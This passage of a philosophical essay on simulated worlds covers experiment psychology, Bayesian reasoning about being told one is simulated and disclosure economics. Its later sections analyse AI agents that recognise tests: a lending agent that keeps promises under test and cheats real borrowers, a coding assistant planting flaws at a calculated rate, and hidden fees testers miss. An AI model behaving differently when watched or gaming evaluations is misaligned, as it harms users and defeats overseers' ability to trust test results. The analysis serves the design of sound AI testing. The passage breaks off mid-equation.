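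So if depositors learned that the researcher was studying bank failures, she could not be sure whether they would exaggerate the panic or suppress it. Asking them afterwards what they had known might not help much. Orne noticed that volunteers often hide what they have guessed because they don't want the experimenter to throw out their results, and that experimenters are happy not to press them.

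### Knowing that the stakes are not real

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give electric shocks to a stranger whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. In one version, 65% of the 40 volunteers went up to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams. The stranger was an actor and received no shocks, but the volunteers didn't know that.

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) repeated Milgram's procedure with a victim who everyone knew was computer-generated. The 34 participants, staff and students at University College London, sat in a room whose walls and floor were projection screens. For 23 of them, a life-sized virtual woman sat behind a window, complained about the shocks and eventually demanded to stop. The other 11 saw her for only a few seconds at the start. She then sent her answers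 as text and never protested.

All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks, while six of the 23 who could see and hear the woman stopped early. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. The average heart rate of those who could see and hear her rose from 70 beats per minute before the test to 78 by the end, while the text group's rose at the start and then fell back. Near the end, the woman stared at the participant and gave no answer, which counted as a mistake under the rules. The typical person who could see her waited 23 seconds before marking the answer wrong, compared with seven seconds in the text group. Eight people repeated the question, as if she might not have heard it.

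Slater and colleagues' explanation is that the participants knew *explicitly* that nobody was suffering, but what they saw and heard gave them *implicit* knowledge that they were hurting someone. If simulated people are similar, a depositor who has accepted that her town is simulated may still feel sick when she sees the bank close its doors.

Everyone in the experiment knew that the woman was virtual, so it measured the effect of seeing and hearing her but couldn't show whether knowing she was virtual made a difference. Some participants said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening, which suggests that the knowledge affected what they did even when it didn't calm them. Slater and colleagues thought the reactions resembled those in Milgram's studies but were less intense. However, the virtual woman protested less violently than Milgram's actor, so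 it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from knowing she wasn't real.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compares real and imagined stakes more directly. In the experiment, 192 students at Ghent University went one by one into a room with two cages of mice connected to a shock machine. The experimenter told each student that five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse was shocked. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 34% said they would not, while 16% of the students in the room did not press it.

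In one experiment, students were more willing to harm one mouse for the sake of five when they thought the mice might be real. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) had already found in *What we say and what we do* that people are more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice is real than when it is imaginary. A simulated depositor who thought that her town's money didn't matter might likewise be more considerate than a real one.

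The students who faced the cages in the mouse experiment weren't certain that the danger was real, though. When asked afterwards, they said they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. Twelve said they had been completely certain of this, but only four of them said they had felt no discomfort. Bostyn and colleagues take this to mean that even the sceptics weren't entirely sure. But the students might have been sure and felt uncomfortable anyway, like the people who shocked the virtual woman.

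The two groups also differed in more than their beliefs, since one read a paragraph while the other saw live animals, a machine and a countdown. Bostyn and colleagues report that earlier studies of moral dilemmas in virtual reality found a similar shift towards harming one to save several, although nobody in them could really be hurt. Some of the gap between 34% and 16% may therefore come from seeing the situation instead of imagining it. A simulated depositor would see the same bank whether or not she was told it was simulated. To isolate the effect of belief, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same scene and persuade only some of them that it was real.

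The results also conflict on whether imagined choices predict real ones. The Ghent students had answered ten imaginary dilemmas in advance, and their answers predicted what they said about the imaginary mice but not what they did in front of the cages. Critics showed that the difference between these two results was not statistically significant, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that their study was too small to settle the matter. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment, had participants choose whether to let two people receive painful shocks or to shock a third person instead. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. When they faced the dilemma a second time, about a third of them switched, mostly to share the pain more equally.

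### Going home afterwards

All these people knew that they would soon return to ordinary life. The session with the virtual woman lasted about ten minutes, and participants could leave whenever they liked. The students in Ghent would get their course credit even if they walked out. A simulated depositor who learns that she is simulated, however, has no other life to return to, and the discovery applies to her childhood, her family and her plans as well as to the bank.

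That could make her behave more normally than these experiments suggest. Shocking a virtual woman has no consequences for a participant once he has left the building, but a depositor who loses her simulated savings still can't pay her simulated rent. She is in a different position from a student who only reads about mice, so the 18-point gap in Ghent may be a poor guide to her behavior.

In other ways, the news could affect the depositor far more than it would a volunteer. She may have to reconsider who made her and whether her world will exist in thirty years. She also never agreed to take part, whereas Orne traced his volunteers' obedience to their agreement to help with research they thought worthwhile. If she discovered that she had been a subject all her life, she might not want to be a good subject, and might even try to spoil the results.

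## Why is being told, or not being told, evidence of being simulated?

Suppose a depositor reads in her newspaper that her town is a simulation. How seriously she should take this depends on how often newspapers in real towns print the same claim. If simulators usually tell their subjects that they are simulated, a newspaper with only ordinary news is evidence that she is not simulated.

Bostrom and Greene both discuss what would show people that they are simulated, but neither calculates how much a notice, or the lack of one, should change a person's credence that they are simulated. The calculation needs only Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence based on new evidence.

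### Counting the notices

Suppose there are 1,000 observers, 900 simulated and 100 real, and nothing in their experiences tells them which they are. Each starts with a credence of 0.9 that she is simulated. Half of the simulated observers then receive a notice that they are simulated, and none of the real ones do. Anyone who gets a notice is certainly simulated. The 550 who don't get one include 450 simulated observers and 100 real ones, so any of them who knows how the notices were sent out should lower her credence to 450/550, or about 0.82.

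More generally, let *s* be an observer's credence before she looks for a notice. Let *d* be the share of simulated observers who receive one, and *f* the share of real observers who receive a false one because of a hoax or a delusion. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then divides by the total. After a notice, her credence in being simulated should be

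*sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*),

and after silence it should be

*s*(1 − *d*) / (*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)).

The table shows the effect of silence when *f* is close to zero. One column starts from 0.9 and the other from Chalmers's 0.25. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that a number as big as 0.25 should affect some practical decisions, such as whether to donate money to protect places one will never visit.

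| Share of simulated observers who receive a notice (*d*) | Credence after silence, starting from 0.9 | Credence after silence, starting from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For someone who starts with a credence of 0.9 that she is simulated, hearing nothing is weak evidence against it unless most simulated observers are told. If the share who are told rises from none to half, her credence after hearing nothing falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. If the share rises from 90% to 99%, her credence after hearing nothing falls from 0.47 to 0.08, because the share of simulated observers who hear nothing has shrunk from a tenth to a hundredth.

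The effect of a notice depends on the likelihood ratio *d*/*f*. Suppose 1% of simulated observers and 0.1% of real ones receive a notice, which makes the ratio 10. A notice then raises a credence of 0.9 to about 0.99 and Chalmers's 0.25 to about 0.77, but it raises a credence of 0.01 only to about 0.09. The last figure is low because real observers would far outnumber simulated ones. In a population of a million with 10,000 simulated observers, 100 simulated observers would receive a notice, and 990 real ones would receive one through a hoax or a delusion.

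If *d* equals *f*, a notice carries no information. Milgrom's economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls a signal "neutral" when it is equally probable whatever the truth is. Dr. Evil's letter is neutral about which of the two he is, because he and his duplicate both receive it. *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) argues that even evidence that simulated people exist gives nobody a reason to think that she is one of them. That is an objection to starting with a high credence that one is simulated, so someone who accepts it can still learn from a notice that simulated people receive more often than real people do.

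The same reasoning supports Bostrom's doubt that "glitches" are good evidence of being simulated. Simulated people can hallucinate and misremember too, so *d* has to include their mistakes. Suppose one person in a hundred, simulated or not, wrongly believes that she has seen a glitch, and one simulated person in a million sees a real one. A simulated person is then only 1.0001 times as likely as an unsimulated person to report a glitch, and a report would raise a credence of 0.9 that she is simulated to about 0.90001. Bostrom adds that advanced simulators could keep anomalies too small to notice, or edit the memories of anyone who noticed one. Either would bring the ratio even closer to 1.

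A simulator also can't choose a policy that raises everyone's credence that they are simulated. If *s* and *d* are both 0.9 and *f* is zero, 81% of all observers receive a notice and become certain, while the credence of the other 19% falls to 0.47. The average is still 0.9, because the drop among observers who get no notice always balances the rise among those who do.

### Statements and demonstrations

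A simulator can best convince her subjects that they are simulated by doing something that would almost never happen in a real world. Anyone could print the claim in a newspaper, but very few hoaxers could make a window appear in mid-air, as in Bostrom's example.

In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *Reality+*, Chalmers suggests ways simulators could give people evidence that they are simulated. The simulators could lift the Sydney Harbour Bridge into the air and turn it upside down. They could show people the source code of the simulation, or private episodes from their own past. They could also give someone buttons that move mountains.

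Such demonstrations can be convincing even if simulators hardly ever give them. Suppose one in a million simulated observers ever sees a bridge turn over, while one in a trillion real observers ever seems to see the same thing. The likelihood ratio is a million, so the sight would raise an observer's credence that they are simulated from 0.01 to about 0.9999.

Chalmers says evidence like this would probably convince him, but it wouldn't be absolute proof. He might live in an unsimulated world of magic, where wizards are trying to fool him. He might have lived most of his life in the real world until someone moved him into a temporary simulated copy. Or he might be hallucinating on drugs. He makes a similar point about Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, who takes a red pill and wakes up in what seems to be the real world. For all Neo knows, his old world was real and the pill put him into a simulation.

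Hallucination probably matters most in practice, because it limits how small *f* can be. If one real person in 10,000 hallucinates a window with a message in it at some point, then a window that only one person sees can't have a likelihood ratio above 10,000, even if every simulator produces one. An upside-down bridge that thousands of people can see, and that is still there the next morning, is harder to explain as a hallucination.

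Greene offers an argument that seems to avoid probabilities. Suppose physicists observe an abnormality. Either they are really observing a world that is not the basement, or the simulation's program has created an illusion, and in both cases they are simulated. This is valid only if there are no other explanations, but the physicists might have a faulty instrument or have discovered something new about the basement world. Greene's argument therefore works for abnormalities that have no plausible explanation in a real world, which means that *f* must be close to zero.

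### Why nobody can prove that she is real

Greene compares testing whether we are simulated to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A shot would prove that it was loaded, but a click is only weak evidence that it is empty.

Suppose the gun has six chambers and is equally likely to hold one bullet or none. After one click, the chance that it is loaded falls from 50% to 5/11, or about 45%. After ten clicks, with a spin of the cylinder before each, it is about 14%. More clicks would bring the chance closer to zero without ever reaching it.

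A person looking for signs that she is simulated is in a worse position, because her tests are not independent. A simulator who intends to say nothing will say nothing every day. The first morning without being told might be some evidence that the town is real, but the thousandth adds almost none.

Physical tests have the same weakness. The search for traces in cosmic rays could find nothing even if our world is simulated, because it looks for the effects of a crude simulation technique. Bostrom points out that human physicists already use improved methods that remove those effects from their own simulations. So *d* is low for this test, and a negative result is very weak evidence that our world isn't simulated.

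In 2017, the physicists Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that ordinary computers can't quickly simulate certain quantum systems, and some news outlets reported this as proof that we are not simulated. Greene answers that a proof would have to show that no program could produce our *observations*, which is a much stronger claim. Simulators don't need to reproduce a quantum system if they can produce the readings that physicists expect from it. Bostrom notes that the simulators might also have quantum computers.

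Chalmers agrees with Greene in the *Reality+* excerpt, arguing that a forest, a pet cat and other people's affection could all look the same in a good enough simulation. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he allows that a simulation that takes shortcuts might be detectable, because its laws of physics would hold only approximately. But a perfect simulation is almost by definition indistinguishable from the world it copies. Greene quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who said of the ground floor of reality that "we wouldn't know it if we reached it".

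In the bottom row of the table, silence reduces the credence to zero because every simulator is assumed to tell every subject. A person who heard nothing could be certain that she was real only if she were certain of every simulator's policy, and anything she knew about simulators might come from one who was deceiving her. Suppose she is 99% sure that all of them disclose and thinks there is a 1% chance that none do. The probability that she would hear nothing if she were simulated is then 1%, so silence lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.08 rather than to zero.

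Consciousness might be an exception. If no computation could feel anything, a person who feels pain could conclude that her mind is not a simulation. Chalmers admits that this issue is harder than the others, and sets it aside by considering people whose biological brains are connected to a simulated world. Someone who shares Godfrey-Smith's doubts about conscious programs may find this argument from pain persuasive, but it is only as reliable as the theory of consciousness behind it. She also could not use it to convince anyone else, because an unfeeling program that behaved like a person would also claim to feel pain.

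### Telling some subjects but not others

Greene and his critics mostly compare worlds in which the inhabitants find out with worlds in which they don't. The bank researcher could instead tell only some of her subjects. The formulas above show how this would affect the others.

If the others don't know that anyone has received a notice, the notice won't affect their credence that they are simulated. But suppose a real country passes a law requiring simulators to notify half of their subjects, chosen at random. Newspapers report the law, and accurate simulations of the country include those reports. A real depositor and an untold simulated depositor both know the policy, and neither has received a notice. If both started with a credence of 0.9, both should lower it to 0.82.

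That could be enough to change what they do. The clerk who was choosing between spending 1,000 coins and saving for a pension switches at a credence of about 0.83. At 0.9, the pension is worth about 922 coins to her on average, so she spends. At 0.82, it is worth about 1,020, so she saves. The law therefore leads a real clerk to start saving, although nobody has sent her anything. But real clerks and untold simulated clerks have matched evidence, so the law affects both in the same way, and a researcher who studies the untold clerks will still predict the real ones correctly.

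This works only if the real people know about the policy too. If the researcher announced in the simulated town that half its people would receive notices, and no real town had heard such an announcement, she would reveal the simulation to everyone in it. For the same reason, a simulation of depositors in 1930 should leave the law out of its newspapers.

Almost no real people have the same evidence as subjects who are told they are simulated. A few real people are falsely told that they are simulated, and a told subject might be a good guide to how they behave. But if the simulator turned a bridge upside down to show a subject that it was simulated, no real person would have comparable evidence. Such subjects would be useful mainly under Greene's exception, for studying the discovery that one is simulated.

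She would also need to keep the two groups apart. If half the people in one town received notices, they would talk about them, and some might withdraw their savings. A baker who hadn't received one would hear the news from every second customer, which would never happen to a real baker. It would be safer to tell everyone in some runs and no one in the others.

The researcher might worry that disclosure by other simulators could ruin her experiment. Suppose there are 1,000 simulators with equal numbers of subjects, and one of them tells all of hers that they are simulated. For the other simulators' subjects, being told nothing lowers a credence of 0.9 that they are simulated to only 0.8999. If 990 simulators tell their subjects, being told nothing lowers it to 0.08, but real people who know about this disclosure will have the same low credence as the untold subjects. Untold subjects therefore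 match real people as well when 99% of simulated observers are told as when 50% are, though fewer untold subjects remain to study. But if every simulator told every subject, every simulated person would have a notice that real people lacked, so no simulated subject would match the target.

A notice saying that some of its readers are simulated would avoid this problem if both real and simulated people received it, much as everyone in a drug trial is warned that they may get a placebo. The notice would be true, and both groups would still have been told the same thing. This could work for a study of living depositors, but not for a study of Europe in 1914, because the real people of that time can't be sent a notice.

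### Whether untold subjects have the same evidence

Some philosophers would deny that an untold subject and a real person ever have the same evidence. According to externalists about evidence, a person's evidence includes the things around her as well as her experience of them. A real depositor who sees a wooden desk has the desk as evidence, but a simulated depositor with the same experience doesn't, because there is no wooden desk in front of her. Weatherson has used this idea against the simulation argument. If it is right, most observers with *experiences* like ours could be simulated while most observers with *evidence* like ours are real.

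Chalmers replies with a series of cases in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that a random half of the world's people have unknowingly taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. You seem to see a cat, and you are in fact seeing normally. Chalmers thinks you should still be only 50% confident that there is a cat. Likewise, if nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, someone looking at a real zebra should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. He then extends this reasoning to a person who knows that all the apparent tables in nine out of ten worlds are simulated and has no sign that her own world is special.

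He argues that most externalists can accept these verdicts, because they already allow other evidence to undermine what a person sees. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio takes what she calls a "radical option", on which the person at the zoo may still *know* that she sees a zebra, even though it would be unreasonable for her to believe it. Chalmers thinks that even on this view, if we knew that most beings like us were simulated, it would be most reasonable for us to be highly confident that we are too.

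The bank researcher probably doesn't need to settle this dispute. She needs her subjects to behave like real depositors. If the program reproduces what happens in a real depositor's head when she sees a desk, the simulated depositor will act as the real one would, whether or not the desk counts as part of her evidence.

Even without being told, some subjects may have evidence of being simulated that their neighbours lack. Bostrom suggests that world-famous people have an extra reason to suspect that they are simulated, because simulators might find them more interesting than other people and might simulate only them in enough detail to be conscious. He calls this kind of reasoning murky. Even if it is sound, it would give a real president the same reason for suspicion as a simulated one, so their evidence would still match.

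### What buyers infer from a silent seller

Economists have studied silence as evidence for decades, usually in markets. Suppose a mechanic gives every used car a certificate with a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each grade is equally common. Sellers can show the certificate or hide it, but they can't forge it. If every seller hid it, buyers would expect an average grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs. The hidden grades would then average 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. That would leave an average of 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would do the same. Buyers would then assume that any seller hiding a certificate had a car graded 1.

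Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom's paper and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) are early sources for the idea. In Milgrom's version, a salesman can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the law requires truthful advertising. If it costs nothing to communicate and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

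But unravelling fails if disclosure is costly or if the person who would disclose may have no information, according to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test sometimes produces no clear result. A seller with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller with no clear result.

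Suppose half the cars are good and the test is inconclusive for one car in five. Sellers of good cars show the result whenever they can, and everyone else says nothing. A buyer who is shown no result should then put the chance that the car is good at one in six. The calculation is the same for a simulated observer with *s* = 0.5, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0. In both cases, silence is evidence against a fact that people would probably have revealed if it were true.

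These papers are about markets, which differ from simulations in several ways. A seller with a good car wants buyers to know about it, whereas a research simulator wants her subjects not to know that they are simulated. She gains nothing by telling them, so others face no pressure to speak either. An observer also can't tell whether anyone is withholding information from her, because if she is real there is no simulator to withhold it. And no truth-in-advertising law stops a simulator from sending her subjects a certificate saying that they are real. Any certificate that real people produced could therefore also appear in a simulation, so they can't distinguish themselves from simulated people the way the owner of a good car can distinguish it from bad ones.

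Some simulators might still want to tell their subjects that they are simulated. Suppose half of all simulated observers live in entertainment simulations whose makers enjoy revealing themselves, and the other half live in research simulations whose makers say nothing. An observer who starts at 0.9 and hears nothing should lower her credence to 0.82, as before. She should also conclude that if she is simulated, she is in a research simulation. Further silence won't lower her credence, because research simulators always stay silent. They do best when their subjects can't tell themselves apart from real people.

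## What can a test reveal if the subject can recognise it?

A simulated baker who learns that his town is simulated might start to behave oddly, but an artificial agent being tested for a job at the bank has a reason to behave perfectly, at least until it gets the job. How much the bank learns from the test depends on what the agent wants and whether it can tell simulated borrowers from real ones.

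### The absentminded driver

In game theory, a player has *imperfect recall* if it forgets something it knew earlier, such as whether it has already made a particular choice. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

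He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because any rule he adopts for one exit applies to the other too. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he turns off with probability *e* whenever he reaches an exit, he gets home with probability *e*(1 − *e*) and ends up at the motel with probability (1 − *e*)². His expected payoff is

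4*e*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *e*)² = (1 − *e*)(1 + 3*e*),

which is highest when *e* is 1/3. The plan is then worth 4/3.

When he reaches an exit, he should be 60% confident that it is the first, because under this plan he always comes to the first exit and comes to the second two times in three. If he now chose a new probability of exiting, for this exit and any later one, he would pick 2/3 instead of 1/3. He would want to change his plan even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect in the bar. The only probability he would never want to revise is 5/9, but a driver who used it from the start would get only about 1.19 on average.

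Piccione and Rubinstein describe one solution. The driver considers only the exit in front of him, and assumes that he will follow the original plan at any other. Turning off is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 1 if he is at the second exit. If he is at the first, it is worth 2, because he has a one-in-three chance of getting home and otherwise reaches the motel. On average, driving on is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He gains nothing by departing from the plan, so he can stick to it.

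In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there was never a paradox. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also argues that the inconsistency is only apparent. Piccione and Rubinstein take no firm view on how to resolve it, but they think a driver who can commit himself in the bar should obviously commit to the best plan. The examples below assume a subject that follows such a plan.

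### A promise under test

Suppose the bank's agent promises every borrower a fixed interest rate but could later raise it. The bank first gives the agent *n* simulated loans, then a real one. Only the real loan matters to the agent. Raising the rate on it is worth 10 to the agent, and keeping the promise is worth 2. If the agent raises the rate on any simulated loan, the bank scraps the agent, which then gets nothing.

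A bank might find a long series of passed tests very reassuring if it ignored the agent's motives and assumed that the agent's conduct was fixed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that misbehaves on 1% of tasks whatever the circumstances. Such an agent would pass all 1,000 tests in a series less than once in 20,000 attempts.

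An agent that recognises the simulated loans will keep its promise on all of them and break it on the real one, for a payoff of 10. A faithful agent would have the same test record, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the bank no information about which kind of agent it has. An agent doesn't need to be clever to behave differently during tests. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues also mention an experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from replicating fast by checking their replication rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except during the checks.

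If the agent can't distinguish the loans and doesn't remember earlier ones, it is in the driver's position. With one test, breaking the promise at once is worth 0, keeping it once and then breaking it is worth 10, and keeping it twice is worth 2. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such situations *simulation problems* and uses payoffs of 10, 1 and 0 in its simplest example.

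Let *b* be the probability that the agent breaks its promise on any one loan. This has to be the same for every loan, since the agent has nothing to base a difference on. It passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *b*)^*n*, and the real loan is then worth 10*b* + 2(1 − *b*) to it on average. Its expected payoff is therefore

(1 − *b*)^*n* × (2 + 8*b*).

Raising *b* makes the real loan more profitable but makes the agent less likely to get it. Setting the derivative to zero gives 8(1 − *b*) = *n*(2 + 8*b*), and so

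*b* = (10 − 2(*n* + 1)) / (8(*n* + 1)).

Where this is negative, the best *b* is 0.

| Simulated loans (*n*) | Chance of breaking the promise on any one loan (*b*) | Chance of failing a test | Chance that a real borrower is cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four tests are enough to offset the gain from cheating. If an agent that always keeps its promise instead cheated on one loan in a thousand, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining an extra 8 on the real loan. On each test, it would have the same chance of losing the 2 it would otherwise have received. With four tests, the possible losses add up to 8, which equals the possible gain. If keeping the promise were worth only 1, as in Tewolde and colleagues' example, it would take nine tests.

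Since *b* is the same for every loan, the agent behaves the same in tests as in reality. If the bank tests 1,000 copies of the agent once each, about 375 will fail. Of the 625 that go on to real borrowers, about 234 will break their promise, which is again 37.5%. The bank can therefore use the test failure rate to predict the failure rate among real loans.

If the agent reasons like the driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's solution, it also has no reason to abandon its plan halfway. With one test, it faces the simulated loan every time and the real loan 62.5% of the time, so its credence that the present loan is simulated should be about 0.62. At that credence, breaking the promise now and keeping it are both worth about 3.85 on average.

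However, the test predicts only what the agent does while it is uncertain whether a loan is real. An agent that has passed four tests would still break its promise on any loan it knew to be real. If it handled real loans for years, it might work out that the bank had finished testing, and its record would then no longer predict its behaviour.

### Catching the agent or restraining it

In the table, the bank catches fewer untrustworthy agents as it adds tests, from 38% with one test to none with four. The tests are still useful, because the agents also treat real borrowers better. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, distinguish the two effects. A test *screens* agents if the untrustworthy ones sometimes reveal themselves, and *disciplines* them if they behave better in reality because they might be in a test. Four tests discipline this agent completely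 but don't screen it at all. If half of all agents are faithful and half are like this one, the bank still can't tell which kind it has hired, though that doesn't matter for this loan.

Which effect dominates depends on how much the agent values doing the job honestly. Our agent would rather keep its promise on a real loan than be scrapped, so enough tests can make it honest. An agent indifferent between the two would do best to cheat with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which never reaches zero. Kovařík and colleagues apply this to a coding assistant that wants to plant security flaws. Its developer runs 1,000 tests and, if they reveal no flaw, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The assistant's best plan is to plant a flaw in about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in real use.

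Chen and colleagues mostly study a worse case, in which the agent would rather be scrapped than do honest work. Suppose an honest real loan is worth −1 to the agent and a dishonest one 1. The agent will never keep its promise more than half the time, because the job would then have negative value for it. With ten tests, its best plan is to keep the promise about 45% of the time, so it passes all ten less than once in 2,000 attempts. More tests would catch almost every agent of this kind.

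The bank also has to carry out its threat to scrap any agent that fails. If an agent that cheats now and then would still make the bank money, the bank might be tempted to hire it even after it fails a test, and an agent that expected this would cheat more. Chen and colleagues show that a tester that can't commit in advance can still screen agents, but can never do better than if it could see which ones were faithful and employed only those.

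An agent that remembers every loan can also be unsure whether a loan is real, if the bank picks the number of tests at random. Suppose the bank picks a number from 0 to 99, runs that many tests, and then makes the next loan real. With the payoffs of 10 and 2, the agent does best to keep its promise on the first 99 loans and break it on the hundredth, which it knows is real, so only one real borrower in a hundred gets cheated.

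But if the bank picks 99, it has to give a real borrower to an agent that will cheat unless it is faithful. If the bank would back out at that point, the 99th loan becomes the last that could be real, and the agent will cheat on that one instead. The bank would then back out there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first loan. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing is useless when the agent remembers everything and the tester can't commit itself, so the tester might as well decide based on how much it trusted the agent beforehand.

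All of this assumes that the agent finds its best plan, which can be hard in a richer test. Tewolde and colleagues also consider agents that face several kinds of task, as when a developer tests a self-driving car in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. Such an agent might behave well in one kind of task because it hopes to misbehave in another. They cite earlier proofs that finding the best plan under imperfect recall is, in general, as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer failed on their simulation problems with more than about 100,000 possible situations. Faster methods found good plans for much larger problems, but could not guarantee that these were the best. A real agent might therefore miscalculate and cheat more or less often than the formula predicts.

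### An agent that can sometimes tell

Most agents will recognise a test some of the time. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that occasionally sees a clue that settles whether it is being tested, and otherwise sees nothing useful. What a test can reveal about this agent depends on whether the clues appear in reality or in the tests.

Suppose the bank runs one test, and half of all real loans contain something that no simulation could, such as a letter from a borrower the agent already knows to be real. The agent cheats whenever it sees such a clue. When it sees none, it keeps its promise, because a real loan is now worth 6 to it on average and cheating in the test would forfeit that. It therefore passes the test and cheats half of its real borrowers. Adding more tests makes no difference, since the agent passes those too.

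If clues appear in half of the tests and never in reality, the agent keeps its promise whenever it sees one. A loan without a clue is now more likely to be real, so the agent cheats on such loans with probability 7/8. It cheats in about 44% of the tests, but it cheats 88% of real borrowers. A bank that relied on the test results would expect half as much cheating as it got.

Chen and colleagues found that clues don't protect an agent that dislikes honest work if every clue has some minimum chance of appearing in any test, so that none proves that a loan is real. The agent has to cheat after at least one kind of clue, or the job would be worth less than nothing to it. With enough tests, that clue will come up many times, and the agent will almost certainly reveal that it cheats. This suggests that the bank should worry more about clues that a loan is real than about clues that it is simulated,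 and should copy the clues that a loan is real into its tests if it can.

Even an agent that can't recognise tests may know what the bank fails to check. Kovařík and colleagues give the agent in their model a third option, which is to do some harm that the tester can't distinguish from good behaviour. The lending agent might keep the interest rate fixed but add a fee that nobody at the bank looks for. An untrustworthy agent would then never be fully honest, because it could always do better by cheating this way without risk. The bank would record that the agent kept its promise, even though the agent charged the hidden fee both in the test and in reality.

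### Agents that watch simulations of themselves

Two agents can also use simulations to learn about each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once will both defect, though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

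Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, ask whether artificial agents could escape this by first watching a simulation of themselves. In the simplest version, a device simulates two agents playing the game and shows the real agents the result before they play. One might hope that each would cooperate after seeing the other cooperate in the simulation.

The simulation can't show either agent how the other will behave, because the simulated agents have no screen to watch. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do next, so both defect, whatever the simulation showed.

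In the *recursive* version, the simulated agents get a screen too. They watch a simulation of themselves, whose agents watch another simulation, and so on. Each request for a simulation fails with probability *p*, so the chain doesn't go on for ever. The pair whose request fails acts without watching anything. The pair one level up watches them and then acts, and the pair above that watches both pairs. The real pair acts last, and only its actions count.

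An agent that has just watched two simulations knows there are two levels below it, but not how many are above. The device simulates exactly *k* levels with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*. If it has simulated at least two, the probability that it has simulated exactly two, which would make this agent real, is *p*, and the same is true for any number of simulations watched. If *p* is 1%, every agent should be 99% confident that it is simulated. The dispute about the driver's beliefs doesn't arise here, because an agent knows how many simulations it has watched when it chooses, so it never faces the same choice twice.

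Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game over and over. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, the one above it to the second, and reality to the last. In each round, the players can see everything that happened in earlier rounds, but they don't know whether this round is the last. Only the last round pays, and round *k* + 1 is the last with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*. So if *u*ₖ is a player's payoff after watching *k* simulations, its overall expected payoff is

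*p*[*u*₀ + (1 − *p*)*u*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*u*₂ + …].

Apart from the constant *p* in front, this is the total payoff in an endless repeated game in which every round pays but each counts for only 1 − *p* times as much as the one before. Economists call 1 − *p* the *discount factor*. Any pair of strategies gives the players the same expected payoffs in both games, so whatever is an equilibrium in one is an equilibrium in the other. (In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.)

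Repeated games allow cooperation because players can punish each other later. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect in a simulation, and otherwise defect. If both follow this rule, each gets 3. An agent that defects has a probability *p* of being real and getting 5. Otherwise it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, and the real payoff is 1. Defecting is therefore worth

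5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*,

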